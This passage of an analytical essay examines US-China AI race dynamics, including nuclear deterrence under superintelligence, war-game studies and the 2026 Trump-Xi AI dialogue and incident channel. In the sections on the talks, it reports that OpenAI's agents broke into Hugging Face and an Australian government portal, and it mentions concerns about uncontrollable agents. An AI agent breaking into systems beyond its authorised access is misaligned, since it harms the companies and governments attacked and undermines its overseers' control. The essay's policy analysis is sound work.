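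A disarming strike would have to destroy or disable every submarine, mobile launcher, bomber and hidden warhead. Thousands of steps would have to go right the first time, with no realistic test beforehand, so even a very capable AI couldn't give a leader a trustworthy estimate of the odds. The defender could make the strike harder by using decoys, moving its forces at random and cutting its control systems off from outside networks. If AI made submarines easy to find in the oceans, states could put missile submarines in lakes such as Superior, Baikal or Qinghai. If it made missile defence perfect, they could smuggle small nuclear bombs into enemy cities, as traffickers do with drugs.

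Fearon also doubts that the wealth AGI might create would change relations between nuclear powers much. North Korea has 7 percent of the population of the United States, 2 percent of China's, and a tiny economy compared with either, but its nuclear weapons make it extremely dangerous to invade. He expects AGI to do more harm by helping small groups make biological weapons and spread propaganda.

His argument is strongest on why a leader would hesitate to launch a disarming strike. It is less reassuring about whether states would have time to prepare for one. Digging in, building decoys and moving submarines would take years, and a nuclear power would start only if it saw the threat coming. Deterrence might therefore survive ASI only between states that were informed enough to protect it. Some of the remedies are also alarming, since bombs hidden in foreign cities could go off by mistake or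 be stolen.

Mueller argues that what leaders believe about AGI matters more for stability than how close it is or what it can do. Suppose a government is certain that its rival's ASI project will succeed unless someone stops it. The government counts being dominated as a loss of 100. An attack would have a 60 percent chance of stopping the project, but also a 10 percent chance of starting a war with a loss of 300, which is an expected loss of 30. If the government thinks there is a 40 percent chance that ASI would let its rival dominate it, an attack would reduce its expected loss from domination by 24 (60 percent of 40). This is less than the expected loss from war, so it waits. If it puts the chance of domination at 60 percent, the reduction is 36, and it attacks. The rival's project is the same in both cases. If Fearon is right and domination was never likely, the government that attacks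 has risked a war for very little benefit.

Japan attacked the United States in 1941 partly because its leaders saw no acceptable future in peace. Mueller can imagine Chinese leaders feeling the same if they thought they were about to lose a decisive race. Rendall and colleagues also warn that even unjustified fears of a first strike could make states quick to use force in a crisis.

Mueller therefore advises the country in the lead not to exaggerate what AGI could do for its military while its rival feels insecure. He admits that Washington has limited influence over this, because the need to attract investors gives companies strong reasons to exaggerate. The companies that told Washington it was in a race may also have been telling Beijing that.

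The leader could also make its AI industry harder to destroy, with better defences, spare capacity and data centres in allied countries. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) propose using this resilience to deter attacks without slowing American progress. In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, Mazarr also prefers resilience, combined with mutual restraint and assurances, to threats of preventive war.

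Resilience works even against a rival with mistaken beliefs. In the example above, if better defences cut the attack's chance of success from 60 percent to 40 percent, even a government 60 percent sure of being dominated would wait. But Hendrycks and colleagues want AI projects to stay vulnerable, so that neither side can make a safe bid for dominance. Mueller points out that a state can't maximize both protection and vulnerability. A rival that already believed the racing argument might also see the new defences as preparation for a sprint, and attack before they were finished.

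### Would a faster race be safer?

If false beliefs are dangerous, it might help to shorten the period in which nobody knows what AI can do, as the political scientist Sarah Kreps argues in the same collection. She thinks the most dangerous time is the "pre-AGI zone", when governments are unsure what their rivals can do and assume the worst. She compares it to 1945 to 1962, when similar uncertainty between the superpowers led to crises over Berlin, Korea and Cuba. In her view, fast progress that everyone could see would align expectations sooner. Once AGI existed, governments could use it to simulate a crisis and learn how a rival would interpret a blockade or a new sanction.

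Kreps assumes that governments and competing companies can see test results, the scale of training and other signs of progress. That has become harder to assume since she wrote, because published test scores don't cover the much stronger models that companies reportedly keep in-house. She recognises that a state that opened up alone could be at a disadvantage, and that simulations could repeat the mistakes of the people who built them. Her argument is for openness, and speed without it could make the uncertainty worse.

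Miles Brundage, who used to work on policy at OpenAI, thinks that speed itself is the danger. He argues that competition already leads companies to cut corners. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind each say in their safety policies that they may relax their safeguards if others do. Two years before he wrote, companies sometimes delayed releasing models for many months, but by 2025 outside testers often had only days or weeks. One result he fears is a "flash war", in which automated military systems react to each other and do serious damage before people can intervene.

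Brundage also thinks the speed of change makes preventive attack more likely. The superpowers had decades to get used to mutual assured destruction, and set up their hotline only after the Cuban missile crisis frightened them. The balance of power in AI could change within weeks, so a government that thought its nuclear deterrent was about to fail might attack on incomplete information. Brundage accepts military threats as a last resort, but only to enforce agreed safety standards that a state has clearly broken. Both sides would then have a better idea of where the red line was than under MAIM.

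Part of the disagreement comes from timing. Kreps puts full AGI 15 to 30 years away, so on her view the dangerous period could last for decades. Brundage predicted that by the end of 2027 computers would do almost every economically valuable computer task better and more cheaply than people. His deadline is a year away, and the current pace of progress fits his forecast better than hers. If he is right, the period of uncertainty will be short whatever governments do, and their problem will be learning quickly enough. Photographs took about four years to correct American beliefs about Soviet missiles, but a government that misread an AI project might have only months to correct its mistake.

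### What happens when people play out the race

Researchers have also used role-playing games to study an AI race. In Intelligence Rising, players act as the American and Chinese governments and companies such as Microsoft and Baidu, and compete to develop "radically transformative AI". The game began in 2018 as free-form role-play and got fixed rules the next year. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) draws lessons from 43 games played between September 2020 and July 2024, which took almost 200 hours. Over those years, players arrived knowing more and more about AI risk.

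The players often divided into an American and a Chinese bloc, and the losing side then used military force to stop the winner from deploying its AI. Gruetzemacher and colleagues report this as a recurring pattern but give no percentage. Their evidence is what the three lead facilitators recalled in structured interviews with an outside specialist. Theft of model weights and research secrets was among the most common events. Several teams often reached the most advanced AI at about the same time, so there was usually no single winner. When players agreed to slow down, deception was common and trust was hard to maintain.

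Abecassis saw a different pattern in two other exercises, Superintelligence Rising and one based on the forecast AI 2027. The American and Chinese players commonly sabotaged each other in secret, which slowed both sides but stopped neither. Even physical attacks had not yet halted AI development in any game he had seen, though he warns that he has watched only a limited number.

Both patterns count against MAIM because the players carried out attacks, when the threat alone should have made most of them unnecessary. Hendrycks and colleagues could fairly reply that real governments would have years to negotiate red lines, while the players had only an afternoon.

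Exercises like these can show which moves occur to people under pressure, and planners may discover a danger they had overlooked, but the exercises can't show how likely a war is. Players risk nothing by ordering a missile strike, and knowing that the game will soon end may tempt them to finish it dramatically. They also don't face generals who object, allies who refuse to help or voters who oppose a war.

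Intelligence Rising was also meant to raise awareness of catastrophic risks from AI, so it is set in a world where transformative AI is possible and everyone knows it. Players start with the belief that Mueller and Clark worry about. The games therefore suggest what governments might do once they are convinced that ASI is coming, but they can't show whether a real president or Politburo would be convinced in time to act, or would be convinced by something false.

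## The US-China talks of 2026

Donald Trump and Xi Jinping met three times in 2026 and discussed AI each time. Their meetings are evidence of how real leaders act, which a war game can't show. If both governments feared losing control of AI more than they wanted to win the race, the meetings were a chance to say so and to start limiting AI. The governments agreed to keep talking and to tell each other about AI incidents. After the last meeting, American officials said the two leaders had also agreed to keep people involved in military decisions.

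### From Beijing to Washington

The first meeting, in Beijing in May, produced little on AI. The Washington think tank CSIS found in *What the Trump-Xi Summit Revealed, and Left Unsaid, About U.S.-China Tech Competition* that the leaders had discussed AI only lightly and that neither government's account of the meeting mentioned technology. Foreign minister Wang Yi's long account of the results, *Briefing by Foreign Minister Wang Yi on China-U.S. Summit and Common Understandings* (2026), covers student exchanges and a tour of the Temple of Heaven but does not mention AI.

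Four days later a Chinese spokesman said the leaders had agreed to hold talks between the two governments on AI, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). This confirmed what Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had told reporters, as The Standard's *China, US should work together to promote AI development, governance* notes. The two countries had already held their first formal talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024, under President Biden.

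Bessent and Vice Premier He Lifeng worked out the details on 20 September, during 12 hours of negotiations at JPMorgan Chase's New York headquarters. Bessent said the next day that the two sides wanted an "incident line", according to Qazinform's *US, China agree to establish AI security framework ahead of Washington summit*. They would then develop shared procedures for the worst threats, including autonomous agents that nobody can control and non-state groups with cyber or biological weapons.

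Trump and Xi met at the White House on 24 September. The American text, quoted in The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026), and the Chinese one, in Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026), describe almost the same agreement in different words:

| | White House | Xinhua |
|---|---|---|
| **Name of the dialogue** | U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue | China-U.S. AI Dialogue |
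| **Purpose** | To exchange views on the risks and benefits of SI | To exchange views on the risks and benefits of AI |
| **Next exchange** | By November 2026 | In November 2026 |
| **Communication channel** | For "SI incidents" | For "AI incidents" |
| **Use of the term "super intelligence"** | The two leaders agreed to it | Not mentioned |

That is the whole agreement on AI. Neither text limits what anyone may build or lets either side inspect the other. Xinhua lists the AI agreement seventh out of eight results.

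Nor does either text define an incident. Some people have compared the channel to the Cold War "red telephone", but Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, points out that it isn't clear which events would justify using it or what each side would have to report. For instance, OpenAI's agents harmed an American company when they broke into Hugging Face in July. Washington might see no reason to tell Beijing about such an incident, although Beijing would learn a good deal from it. The channel also depends on what governments know. The Australian government learned of the Medicare breach three months late, and Washington can't warn Beijing about an accident that an American company hasn't reported.

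### Why Washington says "super intelligence"

Trump's stated reason for renaming AI is that "artificial" makes it "sound fake", as he told the UN General Assembly on 22 September. MeriTalk's *Trump Orders Agencies to Replace ‘AI’ With ‘Super Intelligence’* reports that he ordered federal agencies a week later to write "super intelligence" or "SI" instead.

The order gives "super intelligence" the same definition that federal law already gives artificial intelligence. Business Today's *'AI is like fake news': Trump renames artificial intelligence as 'super intelligence'* quotes that law, which covers any machine-based system that can make predictions, recommendations or decisions for goals that people have set. The term therefore includes a program that recommends films. The White House also used the term for America.gov, a website that answers questions about government services.

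Hindustan Times' *Donald Trump issues order ‘inaugurating era of Super Intelligence’* describes the order as an attempt to improve AI's image. It cites a poll in which 71 percent of Americans wanted stricter guardrails on AI and 73 percent would oppose a new data centre in their community. The order says that today's best systems increasingly represent "a new era of Super Intelligence", but in a passage that praises American innovation and does not mention the military balance. Trump gave his science adviser 60 days to propose a definition of the term for Congress to enact. A definition limited to systems that outperform people would be some evidence that officials had ASI in mind.

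The new name could still cause trouble. On 20 November Bessent spoke of "the SI race" and said, "We must stay ahead" (quoted in Frudd, 2026, *Bessent*). An analyst in Beijing who took the words literally would conclude that the treasury secretary had endorsed the racing argument. The Chinese government apparently hasn't adopted the term, since its accounts of both the September and November meetings refer to AI.

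### What each leader said about slowing down

On the morning of the September talks, Trump wrote that super intelligence would be a big topic but that he wanted "to leave it exactly where it is". He added, "That is China's position also. Our guardrail is the DOJ [Department of Justice]!" The Tribune's *Super Intelligence will be a big topic* reports that officials had floated bolder ideas, such as letting each country preview the other's new models, but had not agreed on any of them.

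After the talks, Trump said that the United States would not slow down and that a country in the lead shouldn't open up its work. "I would rather not integrate", he told reporters, according to CBS News. Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House science office, then warned that the dialogue must not "drift toward global governance", as quoted in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (Stan, 2026).

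Xi's public remarks sounded more cautious. At the White House he said the two countries had a responsibility to "ensure that the development of AI is always under human control". But EdexLive's *Donald Trump and Xi Jinping place superintelligence and human control over AI* observes that he named no rules or safeguards. According to the Chinese account in Hindustan Times' *‘Respect, fairness, reciprocity’: China outlines takeaways from Xi-Trump's Washington summit*, he said in the talks that the two countries should draw on each other's strengths in AI and not guard against each other. This was probably a complaint about American chip controls.

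The two positions are closer than they sound. Xi never publicly asked for slower development, so Trump may have been right that China also wanted to leave things as they were. Xi could believe that people will keep control of AI even if no one slows down. But Katzke and Futerman's case for restraint requires both governments to believe that racing itself makes losing control more likely, which neither leader said.

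### Shenzhen and the promise about military decisions

Nine days before the November meeting, Bessent gave the fullest American description of the dialogue's purpose. He expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release and to "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems". The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that he also said they should "harbor no illusions" about their differences. On 16 November the Commerce Department limited Chinese companies' use of chips in other countries' data centres, under the rule Bessent's Treasury had helped write. Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen three days later.

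The next day Trump announced that they had agreed on "joint guardrails", without explaining what these were. He also told reporters that "whoever wins SI wins". He told Fox News that both leaders wanted "moderate regulations for safety purposes", but not if the regulations would "destroy trillions of dollars of value". This was a change from September, when he had wanted to leave everything alone, but he didn't name any regulations.

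Bessent was more specific, telling CNBC that the two presidents had agreed that people should always be involved in "any military decisions that SI makes". In the same interview he said that no major military operation should be launched without a person involved. The first promise would require a person to be involved when a drone chooses a target, while the second would let drones choose thousands of targets once a general had ordered the attack. The difference matters to both armed forces, and on 30 September Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had announced plans for an Autonomous Warfare Command. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* notes that neither government has explained how the agreement would work or how anyone would monitor it.

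News reports of this agreement rely on Bessent's interview and quote no written text from either government. The White House had not answered a request for more detail when Frudd published his report. In the Chinese version, reported in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026), Xi said only that the two countries should prevent security risks from AI and keep it under human control.

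An agreement that only one side describes calls for some caution. In May the White House said that the leaders had agreed on goals for Iran and North Korea, but Chinese statements affirmed neither, according to the Arms Control Association's *Trump Claims to Discuss Arms Control in China* (2026). Beijing did, however, confirm Bessent's claim in May about talks on AI. Xi had also accepted a similar principle in November 2024, when he and Biden agreed that people, not AI, should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. It was the first time China had said so, according to KIOS's *Biden and Xi take a first step to limit AI* (2024). Asia Financial's *Biden, Xi Agree Humans, Not AI, Must Make Decisions on Nukes* reports that both governments put that promise in writing. The Shenzhen promise, if Bessent described it accurately, extends a weaker form of the same principle to conventional weapons.

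A written version would still reduce the risk of the "flash war" between automated forces that Miles Brundage fears. But it would do nothing about a laboratory losing control of a system during training, and a government could keep a person in charge of every weapon while racing for ASI as fast as it liked.

### First steps out of a trust dilemma?

The most hopeful view is that the two governments are slowly building the confidence they would need to show restraint together. Bessent's list of threats in September included agents that nobody can control, and Chinese regulators had written about the same danger that month. Fudan University analysts argued in May that no country is immune to AI's risks, and that preventing those risks may matter more than the rivalry. Wang Zichen of the Center for China and Globalization, a Beijing think tank, told CBS News that regular work between officials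 could make relations more stable than the leaders' friendship alone could.

But most of the dangers that the two sides have discussed don't require either of them to hold back. Both governments lose if terrorists get a biological weapon, so they can cooperate to prevent that while racing at full speed. And when officials talk about dangerous AI, they often mean the other country's. Bessent said in November that any attack using AI came from "the Chinese models" and that the best defence was for American laboratories to stay at the frontier. His claim about the attacks was wrong, since OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face and an Australian government portal only months before. China's minister of state security had said much the same about American models two months before Bessent spoke.

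Friendly statements can't do much to close this gap, even in a trust dilemma. With Katzke and Futerman's payoffs, a state that has already decided to race gets 2 if its rival holds back and 1 if its rival races too. It therefore has a reason to persuade its rival to hold back, and will praise human control as warmly as a state that sincerely supports it.

The channel would be more convincing if one side used it to report an embarrassing accident that the other would never have discovered. If an American company's agent broke into a Chinese power grid and Washington called it an accident only after Beijing had noticed, Beijing would know that an attacker would say the same. An earlier report that included the agent's records would be much harder to fake.

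Exchanging test results would also help, because each side could check its belief that its own systems are safer. The strongest evidence would come from inspections, or from limits on training that both sides could verify.

### Cheap talk?

The talks may also be cheap talk, meaning promises that a government can make without giving anything up. This best describes what the two governments have agreed so far. A CNN analysis, summarised in Newsbomb's *Γιατί η σύνοδος κορυφής Τραμπ-Σι μπορεί να είναι περισσότερο θέαμα παρά ουσία*, suggested before the September summit that a serious deal would limit AI development or open each country's industry to the other. The leaders did neither. No company has had to delay a model because of the talks, and Washington tightened its chip rules three days before the Shenzhen meeting.

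A phone line costs little and might stop a crisis, so both governments might want one even if they were racing hard, just as the superpowers kept their hotline while they built more missiles. The channel's existence is therefore weak evidence about whether they fear the race. If an agent from one country causes serious damage in the other and nobody uses the channel, or if the dialogue stops as soon as the two sides quarrel over tariffs, it will be fair to conclude that the talks were mostly for show. No use of the channel seems to have become public by early December.

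### A laggard's attempt to slow the leader?

A country that is behind in AI gains from a pause, which would fit Trump's suspicion of anyone who wants to slow AI down. CSIS's *Unpacking President Trump's Visit to China* (2026) concluded in May that Beijing was trying to buy time and head off new export controls. That gave Beijing a reason to seek good relations in general, but there is little sign that it used the AI talks to slow the United States. Only days before the September summit, China's foreign ministry dismissed American appeals for a slowdown as "fearmongering".

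According to Asia Times (2026), Chinese commentators made the reverse claim, that Washington had asked for the talks because it was afraid of losing its lead. It suits each side to say that the other needs the talks more. If officials come to believe their own side's claim, they will treat any offer of restraint as a sign of weakness or a trick.

The stalling theory would be more plausible if Beijing proposed a cap on the largest training runs but refused inspections and kept building its own chips. A cap set just above today's best models would bind American companies immediately and Chinese ones only after they had caught up. Beijing might propose the same cap out of sincere fear, so the proposal alone wouldn't be enough to establish its motive. Its willingness to let foreigners inspect Chinese data centres would be stronger evidence. Washington's answer would be informative too, because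 a government that feared losing control would at least want to discuss a cap it could verify.

The next chance for the two leaders to talk is the G20 summit in Miami on 14 and 15 December. Trump told Fox News that Xi would attend, according to AiF's *Трамп заявил, что Си Цзиньпин посетит саммит G20 в Майами* (2026). It would be their fourth meeting of the year. Since the United States has asked the G20 not to govern AI, any progress will probably have to come from Trump and Xi. They could start by putting the Shenzhen promise in writing and agreeing on what counts as an incident, neither of which would require Trump to slow anything down.
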